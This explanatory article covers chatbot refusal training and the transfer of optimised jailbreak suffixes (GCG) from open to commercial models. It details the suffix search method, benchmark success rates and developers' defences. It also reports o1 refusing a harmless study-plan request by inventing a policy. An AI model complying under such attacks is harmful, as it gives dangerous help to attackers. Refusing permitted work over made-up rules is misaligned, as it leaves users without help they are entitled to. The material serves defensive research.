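# Refusal training as a jailbreak defence for chatbots, and its resistance to transferred suffix attacks

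## What are refusal training, adversarial training and transferred suffix attacks?

Refusal training teaches a chatbot to decline harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Developers show the model examples of good answers, reward the answers that people prefer, or train it on written rules. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply anyway. People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand, trying role-play scenarios and odd phrasings until one worked. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a search program instead. It found short strings, many of them gibberish, that led a model to answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. The team ran the search on small models that anyone can download, then sent the same strings to commercial chatbots. Success ranged from about 2% of requests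 on Claude 2 to about 87% on GPT-3.5.

Researchers in image recognition had faced automated attacks for a decade by then. Their strongest defence was adversarial training: running the attack on the model during training and teaching the model to respond correctly to the inputs the attack produces. Refusal training has no such step, so it would not be very surprising if it failed against a string optimised on the model under attack. It is much less obvious how well it should resist a string optimised on a different model.

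### Tokens, models and chatbots

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("studying" might be one token or two, "study" and "ing"). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(next token | tokens so far). The software around the model picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a stretch of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an opening of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36.

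Under this scheme, a refusal is ordinary output. Refusal training makes a chatbot very likely to begin its reply with "I'm sorry" when someone asks for a bomb recipe, though that opening is still very unlikely when someone asks for a cake recipe. A suffix attack lowers the probability of "I'm sorry" in reply to the bomb request again.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model continues text well but has little tendency to refuse requests. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of data chosen for a particular purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are examples of the behaviour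 the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards are based on people's judgements of the answers. Refusal training applies these same fine-tuning methods to harmful requests.

The public uses a product built around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Such a system may also include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, similarly distinguish safeguards that developers apply in training from those they add at deployment. Researchers measuring refusals need to distinguish the two, because a harmful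 request may go unanswered due to a filter, without testing the model's training. Zou and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem with Claude, whose chat interface seemed to screen prompts before the model saw them, while the programming interface to the same model did not.

The user's text is also only part of what the model reads. The chatbot software places it inside a template that marks whose turn it is, usually after a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the developer. An attacker who types into the chat window controls only the user's part. That is enough for many attacks because, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) points out, these models do not receive instructions and data through separate channels. Text in the user's part can influence how the model treats everything before it.

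### What is in the training loop

Refusal training and adversarial training are easiest to tell apart by where their training prompts come from. In refusal training, the developer starts with an existing set of harmful requests and trains the model to prefer refusing each one. The training data must also include harmless requests. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) note in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that a model trained only on harmful prompts soon gives the refusal message to harmless ones too. This is an extreme case of over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests.

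In adversarial training, the prompts are generated during training. An attack program searches for inputs that make the current model respond wrongly, and the developer trains the model to respond correctly to them. Because training changes the model, the attack then runs again to find new inputs, and the process repeats. NIST defines adversarial training as iteratively generating adversarial examples during training and adding them to the training data with their correct labels. Jain and colleagues likewise describe attacks crafted at each training iteration. The method gets its strength from this repetition, because each round targets the weaknesses left by the previous one, whereas a fixed set of prompts stops being useful once the model has learned it.

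Many people use "adversarial training" more loosely. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean that developers create attacks that try to elicit harmful behaviour and then train the model to refuse. They don't specify whether a program generates new attacks for each version of the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes adversarial training against diverse attacks as a "standard but flawed defense". The claims that adversarial training is standard for chatbots and that it never became standard may therefore both be true, but of different procedures. The strict sense is the useful one for suffix attacks because an optimiser produces the suffixes, and it matters a lot whether the model was trained against optimiser-generated attacks.

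Refusal training on prompts written by human red-teamers, who attack a model on purpose to find its faults, is the hard case for this distinction. It counts as refusal training because the prompts are a fixed collection and no optimiser runs, although the prompts are adversarial and the developer is training against attacks.

Jain and colleagues tried refusal training as a substitute for adversarial training that takes less compute, and called it "approximately adversarial training". They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on general instruction data, with a fifth of the prompts drawn from a large collection of human red-team attacks and paired with refusals. Suffix attacks succeeded 96% of the time both with and without the red-team prompts, and 95% of the time in a second version that started from a model that already followed instructions. But these models complied with 89% to 95%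 of the harmful requests even without an attack, so they had barely learned to refuse. The experiment shows that a small amount of red-team data does nothing against suffix attacks, but leaves open what thorough refusal training can do.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) is a more recent case, closer to the boundary between refusal training and adversarial training. It is based on the idea that a jailbreak changes the wording of a request but not its harmful intent, so the model's response should not change either. The researchers paired each of 100 harmful requests with a jailbroken version from a public dataset, and trained the model to give the jailbroken version the same refusal it already gave to the plain one. The jailbreaks in that dataset came from PAIR, a method in which one language model rewrites prompts to get past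 another. An automated attack therefore generated the jailbroken prompts, but it ran beforehand and never against the model in training. Because the attack was not part of the training loop, this is still refusal training with better prompts.

### How the suffix attack works

Zou and colleagues' method is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds 20 tokens after it, called the adversarial suffix. The suffix starts as filler, and a search improves it one token at a time.

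To improve something automatically, a program needs a number to push down. Here the number measures how unlikely the model is to start its reply by agreeing. The attacker writes a target opening, an affirmative first phrase that repeats the request back ("Sure, here is" and then the thing the user wanted), and computes the loss

L = −log p(target opening | request + suffix).

L is about 6.9 if the model gives the target opening a probability of one in a thousand, about 0.7 if the probability is one half, and zero if the opening is certain. L depends only on the opening, not on the rest of the answer. The attack is based on the assumption that a model which has begun to agree will go on to produce the content, and Zou and colleagues found that it usually did. They had the target repeat the request because, with only the first word as the target, the search could succeed by finding a suffix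 that changed the subject. For example, a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely.

Reducing L is harder with text than with an image. A pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, and calculus gives the direction in which to change it, but tokens can only be swapped whole. Trying every possible swap is impractical, because with 20 positions and a vocabulary of roughly 32,000 tokens, a single step would take about 640,000 trials. GCG instead uses calculus to make a shortlist of swaps, then tests swaps from that list.

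1. The program computes the gradient of L with respect to the tokens of the suffix. This gives a rough forecast, for each position and each token in the vocabulary, of how much the swap would lower the loss.
2. For each of the 20 positions it keeps the 256 most promising replacements, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each of the resulting suffixes, and records the true loss.
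4. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

The gradient gives only an approximate guide to which token swaps will help. The approximation holds for small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one, so many of the suggested swaps turn out to be bad and the program has to test them. Little of this was new in 2023. An older method, AutoPrompt, worked in almost the same way, but at each step it chose one position in advance and tested swaps only there, while GCG considers swaps at every position. With the same number of tests per step, AutoPrompt got the small open model Vicuna-7B to output an exact harmful string in 25% of cases, and GCG did so in 88%. Earlier attempts to break chat models by automatic search had mostly failed, and this small change seems to have been a large part of what made the search reliable.

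This procedure fits a suffix to one request on one model, and the suffix may work because of how its tokens happen to combine with the words of that request. To find a universal suffix, one that works on many requests, the attacker searches for a single suffix that lowers the sum of the losses over a set of requests. Zou and colleagues used 25 requests, adding each new one once the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. An accident that helps with one request will rarely help with the other 24, so the final suffix has to act on something the requests share. The researchers then tested it on 100 requests not used in the search. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained more carefully to refuse.

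The same reasoning applies to searching on several models instead of one. A suffix found on a single model may work only because of that model's quirks. If the program adds up the losses over two or more models, a swap that exploits a quirk of just one gains little, so the search favours swaps that work on all of them. The resulting suffix is more likely to work on another model that the attacker has never been able to inspect, though it may still fail if the models in the search share quirks that the other model lacks. For their main transfer experiments, Zou and colleagues ran the search on two sizes of Vicuna together, and in one run added two sizes of another open model, Guanaco. Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, so it already had something in common with one of the targets.

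### What one search costs

With 512 candidates a step and 500 steps, the program tests 256,000 suffixes. One gradient per step adds 500 more evaluations, for a total of 256,500 per model. Two models make 513,000, which is exactly the budget that Jain and colleagues report for the attack on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together. (A gradient takes more computing than a plain run of the model, but with one gradient to every 512 runs this hardly changes the total.)

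That figure is for one request. In a universal search, the program has to score every candidate on every request added so far. Once all 25 requests are included, a step takes 25 × 513 = 12,825 evaluations per model, and 500 such steps would take about 6.4 million. The real total is lower because the search starts with one request and adds the others gradually.

A GCG search takes far more computation than an attack on an image model, which can need only one to five gradient computations. Jain and colleagues put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude. An attacker runs the search once, on their own hardware, and can then reuse the suffix by sending the chatbot a single message each time. A developer who included GCG in the training loop would have to run new searches repeatedly as the model changed.

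### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients from them. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. GCG needs gradients, so nobody outside the company can run it directly on a closed model such as GPT-4 or Claude. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead runs the white-box search on a surrogate model, usually one with public weights, and then uses the resulting suffix in a black-box attack on the real target. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), an evaluation of defences, still gives GCG as its example of this type of attack. NIST concludes that, because suffixes transfer between models, attackers could use any open-weight model to develop attacks on closed models.

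Gray-box cases fall between the two, with the attacker knowing some parts of the system but not others. Jain and colleagues argue that this is the realistic setting for defending a commercial chatbot, because its weights and moderation models are both secret. Their other reason is that an attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away more easily than find a suffix.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. NIST treats this as part of the white-box case, but someone with all the weights may still run an off-the-shelf attack that ignores the defence. A defence that passes such a test may owe its success to the attacker's lack of effort. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests both kinds of attack. Its training method cut the success rate of fixed attack templates on the open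 model Qwen3-8B from 62.6% to zero. Because a template cannot react to a defence, the researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model from scratch against each defended model. They trained it on 15 harmful behaviours and measured it on 85 others. A transferred suffix is like a template in this respect, because it is finished before it is used on the target model.

### What counts as a success

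The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack. A judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, or another language model, decides what counts as an answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate in the form most studies use. A request counts as a success if the judge accepts at least one of up to K responses as an answer, and the rate is the number of successes divided by the number of requests tried. Both the choice of judge and the value of K can change the rate substantially.

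The same team ran GCG on Vicuna-7B with 50 harmful requests. The attack success rate was 90% when the judge only checked that no refusal phrase appeared, and 34% when the judge was a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answer was. The second judge also passed 24% of Vicuna's responses to the plain requests, so by this measure the suffix raised the success rate by ten percentage points, or five requests out of 50. The sample is small, and the search ran for 250 steps, half as many as in the original. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that a disagreement between two judges does not by itself show which is wrong. Still, a 90% success rate for a suffix attack means very little unless the judge is described. Translating requests into rarely used languages gave an even wider gap, 96.0% against 2.7% over three models. On Vicuna, most of the answers that the researchers read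 simply translated the request back into English.

More tries raise the chance of success even if the attack doesn't improve. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues also put 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, a model known for refusing, a hundred times each. Under the stricter judge, half of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

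Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates support a comparison only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and the judge measures success properly in both. They liken comparing mismatched quantities to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. What a success rate estimates depends on whether the attack is direct or transferred and on the number of tries. The 2023 transfer results are not quite comparable with one another by this standard, because Zou and colleagues took one deterministic answer per prompt from the ChatGPT and Claude models but drew eight random answers from Google's PaLM-2 and counted a success if any of the eight complied.

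## How are ChatGPT and similar chatbots trained to refuse?

The simplest way to teach a chatbot to refuse is to give it refusals to imitate. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful requests with well-written refusals and mixes these pairs with ordinary questions and answers. Training then adjusts the model's weights to minimise

L = −Σ log π(next token of the written answer | request + answer so far),

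where π is the model and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. GCG minimises a loss of the same form. The attacker keeps the model fixed and changes the prompt until "Sure, here is" becomes likely, while the developer keeps the prompts fixed and changes the model until "I'm sorry" becomes likely.

The resulting model declines requests that resemble those in the data, usually in similar words. But this training uses only examples for the model to copy. It includes no harmful answers marked as wrong and no corrections of the model's own answers.

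### Learning from comparisons

RLHF supplies both kinds of correction. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer y to a request x a score r(x, y). Training fits the scores to the formula

P(person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. An answer that scores two points more than another should win about 88% of comparisons.

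The chatbot then answers a large set of requests, and training changes it to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second penalises the model for drifting from π_ref, the model as it was before this stage. The KL divergence measures this drift as the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the model's own answers. It is zero if the two models are identical, and β sets how heavily drift is penalised. Without the penalty, the chatbot could learn to produce strange text that scores well, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared.

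Refusals come from the harmlessness part of the reward. Raters pick the less harmful answer on harmful requests and the more helpful answer on ordinary ones. The developer then has to combine the two signals, since a model rewarded only for harmlessness could score perfectly by refusing everything. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, mention two ways to do this. One is to mix the signals and adjust their weights. The other, Safe RLHF, trains the model to maximise helpfulness while keeping harm within a limit, and raises the penalty for harm whenever the model exceeds that limit.

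The model that maximises the RLHF objective has a known formula,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the model had only two possible replies to a bomb request, a refusal and a recipe, and gave each half the time before RLHF. If the refusal scores five points higher and β is 1, the refusal becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the recipe. The model still writes the recipe about 0.7% of the time. So even a perfect optimiser only makes harmful answers rare. The average in the objective also covers only the requests in the training set. It has no term for the same request followed by an optimised suffix, and the response to that depends on how well the training generalises.

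RLHF is cumbersome, because the developer must train a reward model and keep generating new answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, needs neither. It starts from the formula above, rearranged to give the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the request, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same request. Putting the difference into the formula for human preferences gives a loss that the developer can minimise directly:

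L = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

Here y_w is the answer that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. For a harmful request, y_w is typically a refusal and y_l a harmful answer. When training starts, the model equals π_ref and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the refusal ten times as likely and the harmful answer a tenth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.49.

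DPO produces behaviour much like that of RLHF, but in its basic form it trains on a fixed set of answers, so it never corrects new mistakes that the model starts to make during training. Unlike imitation, both methods explicitly make harmful answers less likely. This may help against suffix attacks, since GCG succeeded less often on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta trained with human preferences, than on Vicuna, which was trained only to imitate examples.

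### Written rules in place of raters

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to replace many of the human judgements of harm with a written list of principles. In the first stage, a model answers harmful requests, criticises its answers using a principle from the list, and rewrites them. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. The developer trains the reward model on those choices, then continues as in RLHF. Anthropic wanted a chatbot that explains its objections to a harmful request instead of replying evasively.

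OpenAI's version of the idea is more fine-grained. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) found that training on human comparisons can make a model too cautious or judgemental in tone if the raters have no precise instructions. Changing the policy later can also mean relabelling the data. They wrote separate rules about what an answer should or shouldn't do, for example that a refusal should not be judgemental. A language model checks an answer against each rule, and the training program adds a weighted sum of the results to the usual reward. The developer can change how the chatbot refuses by editing the rules, with only a little new human data.

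A model trained with rule-based rewards achieved an F1 score of 97.1, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of safety and usefulness, so it is high only if both are high. It measures how well a model chooses between refusing and answering ordinary prompts, so it provides little evidence about resistance to attacks.

### Reasoning over the policy

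In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the training labels, but the chatbot itself never learns their text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) treats this as a weakness, because the model has to work out the policy backwards from examples. Earlier chatbots also had to answer at once, with no time to think about a difficult request. Deliberative alignment addresses both problems in models that write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. OpenAI applied it to its o-series reasoning models, starting with o1, in these steps:

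1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the safety policy into the system prompt along with a request, and have a model reason about the policy and answer. A second model, which can see the policy, filters out poor results.
3. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains: the request, the reasoning and the answer. Since the reasoning refers to the policy, the model has to learn the policy's content to reproduce it.
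4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that can see the policy.

No person needs to write or label the answers. The trained model recalls the relevant rules by itself when a request involves them. In OpenAI's example, a user encoded a request for untraceable payment methods with a letter-substitution cipher and told the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, identified the attempt to trick it, went through the policy and refused. A model that had learned to refuse only plainly worded requests might not have recognised this one.

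OpenAI measured the effect on four sets of jailbreaks and described them in o1's system card, the safety document released with the model (OpenAI, 2024). One set came from real ChatGPT conversations and another from human red-teamers. OpenAI built the third by applying publicly known jailbreaks to its standard harmful requests, and the fourth was StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark of common attacks. To make the StrongREJECT score deliberately harsh, the evaluators try every jailbreak in the set on each harmful request and average the safety scores of only the worst tenth of the answers. The result approximates the model's safety against an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best on each request.

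In the system card for o3-mini, a smaller model from the same series, OpenAI (2025) reported StrongREJECT scores of 0.37 for GPT-4o, which did not reason before answering, 0.72 for o1-mini and 0.73 for o3-mini. GPT-4o already scored between 0.97 and 1 on the other test sets, which left little room for improvement. OpenAI later reported StrongREJECT figures of 0.97 for o3 and 0.96 for o4-mini, but these were the share of outputs that were not unsafe, so they do not show a further rise from 0.73.

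These tests used fixed prompts that predate the defence. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that people had designed the jailbreaks against models without deliberative alignment, and he expected new ones aimed at the chain of thought. A public competition in January 2025 gives some idea of what happens when attackers can adapt to the model. On the Gray Swan Arena, where people compete to jailbreak models, the average user's success rate was 4.0% against GPT-4o, 3.7% against o1-mini, 3.6% against a late version of o3-mini and 1.9% against o1. Although o3-mini had twice GPT-4o's score on known jailbreaks, it was barely harder for people to break. Only the larger o1 showed a clear gain.

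### Does more reasoning help?

If reasoning about a policy makes a model more robust, more reasoning might increase its robustness further. At OpenAI, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) by varying how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini spent on reasoning before they answered. The team did no adversarial training for these tasks and didn't tell the models what kind of attack to expect.

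Many of the experiments replaced harmful requests with arithmetic. The model had to solve a sum while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled, and the attacker tried to make it answer 42, or the correct answer plus one. This task is artificial, but it shows unambiguously whether an attack worked. In one attack, the passage contained many examples of the model giving the attacker's answer. In another, a language model proposed up to 25 attacks, using each failure to improve the next attempt. Longer passages and more attempts helped the attacker, but for a given amount of attacker effort, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning. The same happened in most settings when the researchers planted malicious instructions on a web page the model was reading.

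Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They looked for 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tested each level with the 80 prompts found at the other four.

| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
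| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

The number of attempts doubled between the lowest and highest reasoning levels, a modest improvement. The transfer figures probably overstate the benefit, because every prompt tried at the lowest level had already jailbroken a model that reasoned more, while those tried at the highest had only jailbroken models that reasoned less. The figures also describe transfer between settings of a single model, which are much more alike than Vicuna and ChatGPT.

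Robustness to 35 known jailbreaks, applied to 60 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, rose almost steadily with more reasoning. But when the attacking language model could freely rephrase the requests, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the policy. The attacker would strip out the harmful intent and ask, for example, for an educational comparison of privacy tools. The policy might then permit an answer, in which case more reasoning wouldn't lead the model to refuse, even though the grader still counted the information as harmful.

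GCG is not on the study's list of attack methods. The 35 known jailbreaks came from social media and research papers and may include a suffix, but the published score combines them all. The study also tested two attacks related to GCG. In the soft-token attack, a white-box attacker uses gradients to optimise the numerical vectors that represent tokens, which need not match real tokens. This is more powerful than GCG, and with enough of these vectors it succeeded almost every time, though more reasoning helped the model resist in nearly all the tasks. The study's only gradient-based transfer attack used images that other researchers had optimised against Google's Bard and that fooled GPT-4V 45% of the time. A version of o1 classified these images more accurately the longer it reasoned. Neither experiment tested whether a transferred text suffix can overcome a refusal.

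Later work found limits to this benefit. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same improvement in smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but only if the reasoning stays hidden. If attackers can access the intermediate steps, longer reasoning makes the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, such as those trained on attacked data. These results suggest that longer reasoning strengthens the effect of robustness training but is a poor substitute for it.

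### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

The methods described so far mostly teach the model to decide whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues argue that this makes safety depend too heavily on how a request sounds. They gave o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, a terse technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, asking for the current, battery type, wire length, circuit resistance and probability of a misfire. The user might have been planning a fireworks display or something harmful. In its chain of thought, o3 treated the question as a technical calculation, and it supplied full specifications. The researchers then requested the same information but began by asking how to light the charge. This time o3 matched the request to its policy on weapons and refused in one sentence.

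When given the first wording, GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with a method called safe-completions, declined to provide the specifications or the misfire calculation and explained why. It referred the user to fire-safety standards, a licensed pyrotechnician and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template with no numbers in it. This answer is less useful to a legitimate user than o3's, but it is safer, and it is more useful than a bare refusal.

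Safe-completions build on deliberative alignment. In the fine-tuning stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores the safety of the answer, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward is their product:

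r = h · s.

A harmful request might get one of three answers. Full instructions might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of zero. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal with useful alternatives might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The helpfulness score counts indirect help such as these alternatives, so the model can earn a good reward without answering the question. Minor violations get an intermediate s, so they reduce the reward less than serious ones.

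OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The test is now whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking advice on it. For example, a broad overview of how car thieves operate is now acceptable. The chatbot should still refuse if the user clearly states an intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

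Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and by 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a matched pair that differed only in the safety method. In that pair, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on malicious ones, though safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers comparing the pair rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the other model's, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful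 in 30%.

Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On biology prompts with a potential for misuse, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. An attack success rate that counts every unsafe answer equally would not show this change.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research, beyond OpenAI's, that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. In principle, a model that judges its own answer should depend less on the wording of the request than one that judges the user's intent. But the reward still comes from training prompts, and these experiments used ordinary traffic, so they don't show how an optimised suffix would affect the model.

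### The cost of refusing too much

Whatever the method, training a chatbot to refuse more harmful requests usually makes it refuse more harmless ones too, particularly those that use similar words. XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, checks for this with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without an over-refusal score.

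Better training can improve both at once. On OpenAI's harder set of harmful requests, OpenAI found that GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 71.3% of the time and o1 92%. On XSTest, the share of harmless questions that the models answered went from 92.4% to 94%. The largest change was for requests that combined text with images. GPT-4o had answered only 48% of the harmless ones and o1 answered 96%, while the share of harmful ones handled safely slipped from 99% to 96%. But the smaller o3-mini answered 88% of the XSTest questions, exactly the same as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI tested alongside it. (XSTest consists of edge cases, so a 12% refusal rate there does not mean that a chatbot turns away 12% of ordinary users.)

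Reasoning about rules can also cause over-refusals. In one conversation, a user asked o1 for help with a study plan for a university application. In its chain of thought, the model reasoned that universities warn applicants against cheating with AI, concluded that a policy forbade it to help, and refused, although no such policy existed. OpenAI's automated monitor flagged invented policies in only 91 of about 102,000 responses.

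The balance can also shift toward refusing too little. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, rarely over-refused but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Filters around a model can also wrongly flag harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August 2026 update reduced the number of times the system switched to a less capable model after a biology question by about 85%.

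### What developers disclose about their 2026 models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more about how their models behave than about how they train them to refuse. The few short paragraphs on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) state that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning and that reasoning helps it follow safety policies. They don't give the number of harmful requests in the training data, the shares of answers written by humans and by machines, or the reward used for refusals. OpenAI's training-data summary, published under the EU AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists synthetic and human-written text among the sources, but it doesn't separate out safety data.

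In the card, OpenAI credits new "robustness training" for Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, and the description of the tests shows that attacker models generated some of the training data. Half the test prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, to check whether the resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI describes adversarial training with an automated attacker for prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are meant to override legitimate ones. For jailbreaks, it does not disclose whether the attackers kept adapting to the model as it changed, which distinguishes adversarial training in the strict sense from refusal training on better prompts. ChatGPT's current resistance may come partly from both.

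OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests without the model's production safeguards, so the results reflect training alone. In its tests of cyberattack requests, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59% of the time. Part of a gap like this can come from the choice of prompts. For example, the fixed jailbreaks in the system card come from attackers that OpenAI had told to break its earlier models.

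Anthropic's results are harder to trace to training, because the system prompt accounts for some of the behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm and room for improvement in child safety, and largely addressed both by updating the system prompt on its website. Yuan and colleagues cite the February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which Anthropic reported training the model to prefer answers that both comply with policy and help the user more. That aim resembles that of safe-completions, though Anthropic did not use the same combined reward.

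Refusal behaviour can also change late in development. In October 2026 SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the biology classifiers switched off. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that this variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, although earlier models had refused them under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the difference.

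## Do suffixes found on open models work on chatbots trained to refuse?

In 2023, suffixes found on open models worked on a large share of harmful requests to some commercial chatbots and on almost none to others. Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using Vicuna alone and one using Vicuna and Guanaco together. They tested each suffix, and all three joined into one, on 388 requests not used in the search.

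| Model | No suffix | Best single suffix | Three suffixes joined | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |

Without a suffix, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests, so refusal training was working on plain requests. Telling the model to start with "Sure, here's" raised the attack success rate to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and 13.1% on GPT-4, and had no effect on the other three. The optimised suffixes raised it much further, except on Claude 2, where they succeeded on 2.1% of requests, or eight out of 388. Joining the suffixes together raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 by about two-thirds but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long prompt and responded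 with a request for clarification.

The paper reports its results inconsistently. Its text gives success rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while its table gives 86.6% and 46.9%. The difference is small for GPT-3.5, but for GPT-4 the attack worked on more than half of the requests only according to the text.

The test set is also less varied than its size suggests. The 388 requests come from AdvBench, a collection of 500 that the team assembled for the study. In *HarmBench*, a later benchmark of jailbreaks and defences, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted only 58 distinct harmful behaviours in AdvBench. Many of its requests are therefore probably very similar to the 25 used to fit a suffix.

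The attack success rates may, however, understate how weak GPT-3.5's refusals were. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the suffixes had failed. GPT-3.5 then complied with nearly all of them when the suffix was attached.

### How the count changes the rate

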